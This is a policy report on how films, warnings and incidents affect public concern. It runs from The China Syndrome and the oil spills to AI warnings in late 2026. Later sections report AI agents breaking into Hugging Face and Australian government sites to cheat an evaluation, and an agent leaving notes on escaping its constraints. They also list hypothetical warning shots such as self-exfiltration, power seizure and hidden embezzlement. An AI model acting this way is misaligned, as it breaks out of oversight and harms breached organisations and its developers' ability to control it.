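Films and experts' warnings can give people a ready explanation for an event, which matters most in the first days, when little is known about it. There is less evidence that they change what people believe before an event happens. Most measured effects on opinion are small or brief, though a film can affect policy if an official with influence over that policy watches it.

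### The China Syndrome

*The China Syndrome* opened in more than 600 American cinemas on 16 March 1979, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who is visiting a nuclear plant when it nearly has a catastrophic accident, which the company tries to cover up. A character in the film warns that such an accident could devastate "an area the size of Pennsylvania". Three Mile Island is in Pennsylvania, and the accident there also involved a loss of coolant.

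Journalists used the film, a thriller set in a control room, to explain the accident because few of them knew much about reactors and nobody could film the damaged core. According to Krämer, in *The Politics of Independence*, television and newspapers borrowed the film's title, story and images, and the *New York Post* said two days into the crisis that the public believed Fonda more than the energy secretary. Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media* adds that some reporters went to see the film near the plant to get an "inside view", and that much of the coverage attributed the fictional company's malice to Metropolitan Edison.

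It is harder to show that the film changed public opinion. In *Jane Fonda's role in global warming*, Dubner and Levitt half-seriously proposed Fonda as a villain of climate change. According to The American Prospect, which mocked the idea, they argued that the accident did no serious harm but that fears created by the film stopped the industry from building new plants. However, American reactor orders had collapsed before the film opened.

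The polls don't suggest a large effect either. Harris polled people on the safety of nuclear plants before the film opened and again just after the accident, so the change in answers should reflect both events. The only notable change was a 5-point fall in the share answering "very safe". Resources for the Future also found that three months after the accident, sympathy for the antinuclear movement was only 4 points higher than in 1978.

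The film more plausibly affected what people thought of the company. It was about a cover-up, and most Americans came to believe that Metropolitan Edison had concealed the danger. But the company's early statements were too reassuring, so people might have reached the same conclusion without the film.

An earlier accident attracted much less attention. In 1966 some of the fuel melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and many Americans first heard of it from John Fuller's book *We Almost Lost Detroit*, published nine years later. There was no popular film about reactors in 1966, but there was also no mass antinuclear movement and no evacuation. The comparison fits the idea that an event attracts attention when people already have a way to interpret it, but it doesn't show that the interpretation has to come from a film.

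### Attention, belief and policy

Films have their clearest effect on attention. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming abruptly causes a new ice age. Leiserowitz reports, in an essay named after the film, that traffic to websites about global warming rose from 10 days before its release until 19 days after. In 2020 the influence ran the other way, when an outbreak drew people to *Contagion*, a 2011 thriller about a deadly virus. The film rose from the 270th most popular title in the Warner Bros. back catalogue in December 2019 to the second within about three months.

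Researchers in three countries measured whether *The Day After Tomorrow* changed beliefs. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, before and after they saw it. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, and concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species rose too. But people thought they were slightly less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes. In small discussion groups a month later, one participant said that "the feelings fade" as daily life goes on. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, surveyed 1,118 German filmgoers, who also thought climate change less probable after the film but were more willing to act on it.

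In the United States, 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Big Think notes that films with a message tend to attract people who already agree with it. That may matter less for this film, since only 5% of the Norwich audience said they came out of interest in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer. Leiserowitz also reports that the film's effects remained after adjusting for demographics and politics.

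But only about 10% of Americans saw the film in cinemas. Even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by only about 1 point. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26% in March 2004, shortly before the film's release, to 41% in 2007. Most of that rise must have had other causes, and it only brought worry back to its 2000 level.

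About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. The political scientist William Adams and colleagues polled people just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear war or defence policy. Most viewers presumably already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. Secretary of State George Shultz also appeared on the same channel straight afterwards to defend the government's policy.

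President Reagan had seen the film a month earlier and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". People sometimes credit the film with the arms treaty he signed in 1987, but much else happened in those four years, including a change of Soviet leader.

There is better evidence that *WarGames* affected policy. In the film, released in June 1983, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it the weekend it came out and asked General John Vessey, his senior military adviser, whether it could really happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Vessey replied a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers.

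Specialists already knew what Vessey reported. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned about the same weakness in 1967, and the film's writers had consulted him. The film led someone who could order an answer to ask the question. Real events also helped. That summer the FBI identified a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. When one of them testified to Congress in September, the chairman opened the hearing with a clip from *WarGames*.

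*Contagion* may have had a smaller effect of this kind. Britain's health secretary, Matt Hancock, said in 2021 that the film had influenced his decision to order enough vaccine for every adult, though it wasn't his main source of advice. Politicians like telling such stories, and nobody can check how much vaccine he would have ordered without the film.

### Stories about rebellious machines

Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers are much older than AI. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers exterminate humanity, and films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* made the idea familiar worldwide. When an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's network, almost everyone can see why that might be ominous without an explanation.

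Some surveys suggest these stories influence opinion. Stephen Cave and colleagues (2019) showed about a thousand British people eight common ideas about the future of AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, made people more excited than concerned. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Both results are correlations at best. The films may have frightened people, or writers may keep using the plot because it matches a fear audiences already have.

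A century of fiction about autonomous AI hasn't made it the public's main fear. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, more Americans said they were concerned about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own.

Stories of AI rebellion may make dull failures seem unimportant. That September, politicians gave far more attention to the agents' break-ins than to the false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. A rogue agent fits the familiar plot better than an analyst who trusts a chatbot. But the ship story also lacked official confirmation, and it does have a parallel in *WarGames*, where officers prepare for war because they believe what a computer shows them.

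An experiment gives some evidence against this worry. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more in any case. But front pages and legislative calendars have limited room, and the experiment didn't test how editors or politicians choose between subjects.

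Fiction could also make real warnings seem made up. *The Day After Tomorrow* did this to some degree in Norwich and Germany, where people found climate change less probable after watching the film's exaggerated version of it. One Norwich participant complained that viewers couldn't tell "where the truth ended and Hollywood started". Someone who knows AI takeover only from *The Terminator* could easily dismiss a researcher's warning for the same reason.

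A film may therefore make a danger seem less likely beforehand and easier to recognise once something happens. Two days after *The China Syndrome* opened, the *New York Times* reported that nuclear experts disagreed about its accuracy, and ten days later reporters were using it as a guide.

### The warnings of 2026

AI company employees and well-known researchers issued a series of public warnings in the second half of 2026. In July, employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. More than 1,200 had signed by 29 July, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

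ABC7 San Francisco's headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the employees' request. Their statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, in case they became necessary. The report also connected the statement with a recent security incident at OpenAI, so many readers encountered the warning and the incident as one story.

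On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning over unsafe development (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

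Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations on grounds of conscience among the events that can raise alarm without an accident. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon's resignation was more credible than most because he gave up his equity to leave. Hubinger's reply may have damaged Anthropic more than the resignation did, because a company can call someone who leaves disgruntled but can't easily say that about a senior researcher who stays.

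In November Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, predicted a "Chernobyl" of AI. *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026) summarises a *Guardian* interview in which he said that AI could cause a large-scale accident within the next year, such as a temporary blackout of electricity grids or financial systems. He repeated the warning to Channel 4 News two weeks later. Anthropic's new shareholders bought their shares even though its chief executive had warned them about the technology, as the interviewer noted in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

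Hinton's prediction of an "AI Chernobyl" gives journalists a name for an accident that hasn't happened. Without such a name, people may not connect a blackout with software. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because a software fault had disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, but few people remember it as a software failure. If AI contributed to a similar blackout in 2027, people would probably be calling it an "AI Chernobyl" within hours. The comparison could also make a day without electricity seem minor, because the Chernobyl reactor fire contaminated much of Europe.

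### Can a warning be a focusing event?

A warning can meet much of Birkland's definition. Coxon's resignation was sudden, it suggested the possibility of future harm, and the public learned of it at the same time as officials. It fits the other two conditions less well, because a danger to all of humanity doesn't fall on any definable community, and public warnings from AI researchers are no longer rare.

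Most Americans followed the news of AI companies' calls for slower development, but hardly any named technology as the country's top problem. Break-ins by AI agents were in the news at the same time, so nobody can tell what effect these warnings would have had alone.

Earlier warnings have also tended to work in combination with something people could see. The climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in June 1988 that global warming had already begun. His testimony made front pages, but he gave it on a very hot day during one of the worst American droughts in decades. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which warned about pesticides, began to appear in 1962, just before Americans learned that the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. Kingdon's point that a disaster usually needs an accompaniment seems to apply even more to warnings.

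### Preparation or fatigue?

Some writers on AI risk argue that a warning shot will only create lasting concern if the public is prepared for it. They say people who have often heard that an AI might deceive its developers can recognise the first serious case as an example of a larger danger, while people who have never heard this will treat it as a malfunction. Prior warnings also mean that reformers will have proposals ready. Opposition to nuclear power after Fukushima grew most in countries that had reacted strongly to Chernobyl, which offers some support for this view. But those countries had experienced a real accident, which prepares people much more than a written warning does.

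COVID-19 is a discouraging case because it led to little prevention, even though experts had warned about a pandemic for years and *Contagion* had shown one in some detail. Bill Gates, who had said in a widely watched 2015 talk that the world wasn't ready for the next epidemic, even became a suspect. In a May 2020 YouGov poll, 28% of Americans believed that he wanted to use vaccines to implant microchips in people. AI companies may be more exposed to this kind of suspicion because they warn about a product they sell.

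Repeated warnings could also lose their effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks, cancelled the threat, and found that they were less afraid the next time. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

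Other research finds that people are more forgiving of false alarms. In 1996 many residents of the South Carolina coast evacuated because of Hurricane Bertha, which missed them. When Hurricane Fran threatened a few weeks later, the false alarm had little influence on who left, according to Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998). In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided whether to salt icy roads on the advice of a forecasting aid. Telling them the probability of frost made a significant difference to whether they followed the advice, but slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not.

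None of these warnings closely resembles a warning about AI. People learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but a prediction that AI may someday destroy humanity has no date by which it can be proved wrong. That keeps it from becoming an obvious false alarm, though people may still get bored with it. Warnings about specific systems are easier to discredit. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics still cite the episode as an example of hype.

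The polls don't yet show fatigue. After three years of warnings about extinction, liberals were much more worried than before that AI would end humanity, and conservatives were about as worried as before. Hinton's prediction will be a harder test because it has a deadline. If there is no large accident by late 2027, his critics will be able to point to that date, even though he said only that one *could* happen and gave no probability.

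## How do companies and campaigners contest what an event means?

Companies, officials and campaigners start arguing about what a disaster means before investigators know what caused it. Researchers call this a framing contest. One side may describe a freak accident and another the predictable result of cutting corners, and people who believe different accounts will want different remedies. The outcome depends more on who was already organised, what proposals they had ready, and whether their opponents could block them than on how bad the event was.

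### A model of the argument

In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) built a model of these contests from fifteen crises. People first disagree about how serious the event is. Some call it an unfortunate incident that needs no special response. Others accept that it is serious but see it as a threat to basically sound arrangements. A third group treats it as proof that those arrangements are faulty.

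Two further disputes follow, over blame and over policy. In the first, leaders can accept or deny responsibility, and their opponents can press the point or let it go. Leaders usually escape if opponents let it go. If opponents press, accepting responsibility tends to be costly, while denying it leads to a showdown that either side may win. The policy dispute has four combinations:

| | Critics want a completely new approach | Critics want modest reforms |
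|---|---|---|
| **Defenders refuse any change** | Deadlock, unless one side has the votes to impose its will | Deadlock |
| **Defenders give some ground** | Fast symbolic change, slower and smaller real change | Negotiated small changes |

A dispute about what caused an event may help decide an election. On 11 March 2004, three days before Spain voted, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. José María Aznar's government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, even as evidence grew that Islamists were responsible. Voters could connect an Islamist attack with Aznar's support for the Iraq war. His party had led in the polls but lost the election, though researchers still argue about how much the government's handling of the bombings contributed.

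The model is better for classifying outcomes than for predicting them, because it doesn't specify which position each side will take. Boin and colleagues also designed it for politicians, and it fits companies somewhat less well because they don't face voters.

### How the story of nuclear power changed

*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (Gamson and Modigliani, 1989) examines about four decades of American television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns. It sorts the coverage into "packages", each with a central idea and catchphrases and images that call it to mind.

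Until the end of the 1960s, the "progress" package had hardly any competition. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* connects this package with a wider American faith that technology could fix energy shortages. Gamson and Modigliani thought the partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor in 1966 attracted so little notice because journalists had no other story to fit it into.

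By 1979, supporters and opponents of nuclear power had several ways to interpret it. After the 1973 oil embargo, supporters had added the argument that it would provide energy independence. Opponents could say that the industry answered to nobody ("public accountability"), that reactors cost too much, that gentler sources of energy were available, or that people had created something they couldn't control ("runaway"). A more ambivalent interpretation, the "devil's bargain", accepted that nuclear power had benefits but expected terrible consequences.

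After Three Mile Island, the accountability and runaway packages became the main ways of reporting on nuclear power, according to the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet in Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for bad construction and poor management at other plants. In Nisbet's account, the shift partly reversed from 2001, when the Bush administration revived the energy independence argument, although he calls the shift permanent. The attacks of 11 September then made reactors look like targets, and a few years later supporters began presenting them as an answer to climate change.

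Opponents also had to keep revising their case. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that applies a similar method to 34 years of antinuclear rhetoric, finds four successive packages and concludes that such rhetoric needs to be maintained.

Gamson and Modigliani treated media coverage and public opinion as parallel, with people also drawing on their own experience and conversations. They did not show that coverage caused opinion. This weakens the case for the advice in *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that urges people working on AI governance to influence the media before a warning shot, perhaps with realistic fiction.

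### Two oil spills

Congress passed a major law after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989. It passed no comparable law after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, although the explosion killed eleven workers and the well leaked for 87 days. Estimates of that spill run from 134 million gallons to more than 200 million, roughly 12 to 20 times as much as in Alaska.

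Much of the 1990 law had already been proposed when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Congress had been trying for years to replace a patchwork of rules on different kinds of spill, but couldn't agree on whether federal law should override stricter state laws. (Birkland puts the deadlock at fourteen years and *Spill sparks reform, leaves lasting scar* at ten, presumably because they use different starting dates.) Pictures of blackened shores and dying otters made further delay hard to defend.

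Passing the bill still took almost 18 months, as Mulkern (2010) recounts in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*. The states kept their stricter laws. President George H. W. Bush, who wanted an environmental record to run on, threatened a veto unless the bill capped oil companies' liability for damages, and he got a cap of $75 million. The oil industry supported the result. The House had passed its version 375 to 5, and both chambers passed the final bill unanimously.

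In 2010 the main proposal was to remove that cap. Republicans, the industry's trade group and some Democrats from oil-producing states opposed it, arguing that unlimited liability would drive small companies out of offshore drilling. The House passed a bill in July, but the Senate put off its vote, and the midterm elections in November gave Republicans control of the House. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute told Mulkern that Republicans in 1990 had felt pressure from voters to act, while Republicans in 2010 thought they could win votes by defending oil companies.

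Taylor also thought the Gulf spill had produced fewer striking pictures. This is only partly convincing, because a seabed camera showed live video of oil pouring from the well for weeks. But much of the oil stayed underwater or far from shore, and the video didn't show any beaches. Hoffbauer and Ramos (2014) note that news organisations, environmental groups and government were slow to take up the spill, and that much of the later attention went to its legal and economic consequences.

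The Gulf spill led to narrower reform than the *Exxon Valdez* spill, even though people saw its cause more broadly. "The Gulf is seen to be a systemic breakdown," the law professor Zygmunt Plater told the Insurance Journal (2010), contrasting it with the blame that fell on the *Exxon Valdez*'s captain. A national commission agreed, finding failures by BP, Halliburton and Transocean that cast doubt on the whole industry's safety culture. But because three companies were involved, each could blame the other two, and their executives did so before a Senate committee in May 2010.

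Isacks's claim in *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* that Congress failed to act is slightly too strong, because in 2012 Congress directed 80% of the civil pollution fines to restoring the Gulf Coast. But that law did nothing to make drilling safer. The executive branch did more, winning a settlement of over $20 billion from BP and later tightening the rules on controlling wells. The first Trump administration then weakened those rules, since regulations are easier to weaken than a law that passed unanimously.

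Party politics seems to be the difference that mattered most, though two spills are too few to establish this. Democrats controlled Congress both times, and Senate Republicans offered their own oil spill bill in 2010, but the two parties were able to agree on the contents of a bill only in 1990. BP's agreement to pay far more than the cap required may also have made changing the law seem less urgent.

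### Why organised groups matter

Birkland found that attention tends to become policy when an organised group is ready to use it. Earthquakes and hurricanes both destroy towns and get heavy coverage, but they led to different discussions in Congress. Seismologists and engineers had long worked together on earthquake safety, and after a large earthquake they could tell Congress what to fund. No similar group pressed for better hurricane preparation in the years he studied, so legislators talked mostly about relief for the victims.

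The nuclear debate had strong organisations on both sides, which helps to explain why Three Mile Island in 1979 produced less concrete results than the Alaskan oil spill in 1989. After an oil spill, environmental groups could mobilise, while oil companies had little to gain from attracting attention. Organisation therefore helps reformers most when their opponents are less prepared to fight. AI looks more like nuclear power in 1979 than oil in 1989, because it has well-funded companies, several kinds of campaigner and an administration with strong views.

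### What companies say

Companies that face blame for a disaster tend to use some combination of five replies.

- **It was an isolated fault.** After Chernobyl, American nuclear companies pointed out that their reactors had containment buildings and the Soviet one did not. In Bisconti's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, which describes interviews with 50 people, this was one of the two most persuasive safety messages.
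- **Somebody made a mistake.** Exxon dismissed its tanker's captain, Joseph Hazelwood, who had admitted to drinking vodka before the voyage. A jury acquitted him of operating the ship while drunk and convicted him only of negligently discharging oil. Attention to his drinking left less for the ship's single hull and the poor preparations for a cleanup.
- **We are sorry, and have fixed it.** In February 2007 the airline JetBlue left passengers sitting in grounded planes for hours during an ice storm in New York. Its chief executive apologised repeatedly and within a week had published a "bill of rights" promising compensation. The airline recovered, but delays at other airlines kept the subject alive, and in 2009 the government limited how long airlines could hold passengers on the tarmac.
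- **We will police ourselves.** Within a year of Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The other successful message in Bisconti's interviews was that the industry had learned from that accident.
- **Regulation will make us fall behind.** At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Governments make this argument as readily as companies do.

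A company's replies to an event sometimes conflict. If it calls a fault isolated, it has trouble explaining why its whole industry needs a new inspection body.

### What campaigners say

Campaigners mostly try to make an event seem typical. After Deepwater Horizon, BP's critics could point to an explosion at its Texas City refinery that had killed 15 workers in 2005, and to a pipeline leak in Alaska the following year. In *Framing a Disaster in Multiple Media*, Merry found that environmental groups responded to the spill with explanations they already had, before the details were known, and used it to assign blame for other harms too. Merry calls this "blame-casting". Assigning blame early is risky because the facts may turn out differently, but a group that waits for the official report may miss the chance to change policy.

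Accusing a company of concealment is often more damaging than accusing it of carelessness. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that Ford had known the fuel tank of its Pinto car was prone to catch fire in collisions, and had decided that deaths would cost less than repairs. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars the next year. Few people remember that the cost calculation which made the story famous was an analysis, written for regulators, of rollover fires across all American cars.

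Campaigners also warn that the next event will be worse. On 6 May 1979 at least 65,000 people marched in Washington against nuclear power, some chanting "No more Harrisburgs", a reference to the city nearest Three Mile Island. But public alarm is of limited use without a specific demand. After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, local campaigners asked for a ban on private handguns. More than 700,000 people signed their petition, and Parliament had banned nearly all handguns by the end of 1997. "Make AI safe" would work much less well as a petition, because people who signed it might want very different laws.

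### The contest over AI in autumn 2026

The disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Australian government websites led to a dispute over all three questions in the model. People even disagreed about what to call the break-ins. *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act* (Knox, 2026) called them "attacks" in its headline and treated them as a matter for world leaders, while OpenAI preferred "a new kind of cyber incident".

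OpenAI apologised on 29 September, six days after Australia's prime minister had made the first case public. According to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, the company admitted that it should have told the government in mid-August, when it first learned of the suspected breaches. It said it had waited so that it could give a full account. It had since replaced agents' live internet access with stored copies of web pages in the research environments concerned, and said its current monitoring would have caught the activity. It also promised that its chief strategy officer would appear before Australia's Parliament.

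In this apology, OpenAI accepted blame for the late notice, a specific failure that a company can correct. It described the break-ins as part of "an emerging global challenge", which makes them seem less particular to OpenAI. That is partly fair, since Anthropic's agents had also compromised other organisations. But OpenAI is then using the campaigners' argument, that the incidents form a pattern, as a defence. Smalley and Greig quote a security executive who drew the opposite conclusion, that AI companies need independent enforcement because a system shouldn't be responsible for containing itself, though his own company sells security.

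The Trump administration took two positions on severity at once. President Trump kept calling fears of AI a "hoax", but on the day OpenAI apologised he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). In the model, the new name is a clear example of symbolic change.

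The Accord has since become more concrete. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. This sequence fits what the model predicts when critics want a complete change and defenders make some concessions.

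Companies normally defend existing arrangements after an accident. The calls for a slowdown fit this pattern less well, because some came from the companies' own leaders, who publicly supported slower development while continuing to build new models. Both the public support and the continued building have brought them lawsuits.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the support of the companies' leaders for slowing down AI was an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

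On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued for nearly the opposite reason, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Because executives issued those warnings themselves, they would find it hard to dismiss them as exaggerated.

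Australia has gained the most specific concessions so far, including an apology, a senior witness for its Parliament and changes to how OpenAI runs its tests. The White House has an agreement that didn't need a vote in Congress. The companies have committed to using auditors, but the commitment isn't legally binding, so a company that misses the December deadline won't have broken the law. Campaigners for a halt have a court case to argue but haven't obtained a halt. The polls hardly moved in September, so none of these groups has clearly won the argument about severity.

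### Do voluntary commitments end attention?

Voluntary commitments seem to reduce demand for regulation more reliably than they reduce worry. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict government rules when they learned that companies had voluntarily adopted fairly modest environmental measures. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. An accord that includes most of the leading American AI developers comes fairly close to this, though the experiments were about pollution and measured immediate reactions.

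The nearest precedent is the set of voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, and that nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. They averaged 53% overall and 17% on protecting their models from theft. Americans were about as concerned about AI in 2026 as in 2023, so the commitments evidently didn't reassure them. But few voters had ever treated AI as a leading issue, and the gaps in compliance caused no public outcry.

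Whether companies keep their commitments depends a good deal on who checks. The American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care after a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that in the early 1990s its members were reducing pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections or real penalties. By contrast, the nuclear industry's institute inspects plants and reports its ratings to the companies' chief executives, and poor ratings can raise a plant's insurance costs. It also works alongside a government regulator that can close a plant.

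The White House Accord falls between the two, with outside auditors but no legal penalty. Unlike a general promise, its deadlines could prolong attention, because they give journalists a date to ask each company who its auditor is. If all six companies can answer, coverage will probably be brief. A missed deadline, or an auditor who resigned in protest, would give campaigners evidence of a broken promise to use in their existing lawsuit.

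## Which kinds of AI incident could sustain concern for years?

An incident in which a developer's own agents cause wide damage is probably the most likely to keep people worried about AI for years. A biological attack that someone carried out with an AI's help ranks second. The ranking is based on scores for nine kinds of incident on six features that seemed to matter in past cases. The scores are this reference's own judgments, and few past cases support the criteria, so a difference of one point means little. The ranking doesn't account for how likely each incident is to happen.

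General worry about AI has limited room to grow. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that the share of Americans worried about the increased use of AI rose from 68% in 2023 to 73% in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Salience has far more room to grow, because very few people name AI as a leading problem. A lasting effect would therefore probably appear as higher salience, or as stronger feelings among people who were already worried. Feelings may have begun to strengthen. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

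### The proposed warning shots

In most of the warning shots that writers on AI risk have imagined, an AI does something hard to explain as an ordinary malfunction. In one, a developer catches a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer outside the company. In others, an AI takes control of a data centre, or tries to seize power and fails. Some writers expect less dramatic incidents, such as AI systems that embezzle money and hide the evidence. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj fears that an AI could shut down a power grid or a city's water supply, or misdiagnose patients throughout a health system.

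Researchers could also stage a demonstration instead of waiting for an accident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how to set up controlled scenarios that would convince people, and which warning shots would matter to which decision-makers. A demonstration that worries generals might not concern voters. Sceptics can also dismiss any demonstration because it was staged.

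The break-in at Hugging Face nearly matched several of these proposals. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke in to cheat on an evaluation. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a collection of reactions, cites a Reuters report that the AI was loose for almost a week. Reuters also found that in one case an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

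Many insiders saw this as a warning shot. Sam Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some training, though he didn't make clear how much. Soon afterwards, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The public reacted much less. A week after the disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications, and polls in September barely moved.

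### Would any of them be enough?

People who put their hopes in warning shots expect events to persuade people whom arguments have not. The Forecasting Research Institute found some support for this in 2023, when it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half were worried experts, and half were sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate of the risk was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Theoretical arguments had hardly moved the sceptics, but they said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. One of the best tests the two groups could find was whether evaluators would discover an AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down.

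But answering even that kind of question would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. In the study's fuller results, a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would have raised the sceptics' estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%. Those numbers may understate how alarmed the sceptics would be, since a forecaster who expects a disaster to lead to strict regulation could reasonably think that extinction had become less likely. The study also included only 22 carefully chosen people, who can't represent the public.

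Other writers doubt that people would recognise a warning shot. An AI that tries to do harm and fails will often look clumsy, and its developer will fix the fault and move on. After the Hugging Face break-in, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for finding the limited damage reassuring. It compared this to learning you have early-stage cancer and relaxing because the first symptom is a mild cough. That comparison is convincing only to people who already believe that the danger from AI will grow.

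An incident may also fail to sustain concern because its cause stays unclear for too long. In one imagined scenario, an AI that controls hospital equipment kills thousands of patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on a different explanation, and some have stopped following the story.

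Some researchers doubt that a useful warning shot will come, because an AI would have to be capable enough to frighten people but not capable enough to succeed, or to wait until it could. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this view, since the agents got into real systems and their developers caught them. A more capable AI might still hide better. Some campaigners think a catastrophe isn't necessary, because job losses or a clear explanation of the danger could be enough to make politicians act, particularly if they realise that they are in danger too.

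### Six criteria

The ranking gives each kind of incident 0, 1 or 2 points on each of six criteria.

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Almost none | Gradual, private or hard to see | Deaths or disruption that are obvious at once |
| Attribution to AI | People mostly blame something else | AI is one disputed cause among several | People quickly agree that an AI did it |
| Victims | Organisations, or strangers far away | Ordinary people, but few become known or most could have avoided the risk | People the public can easily imagine being or knowing |
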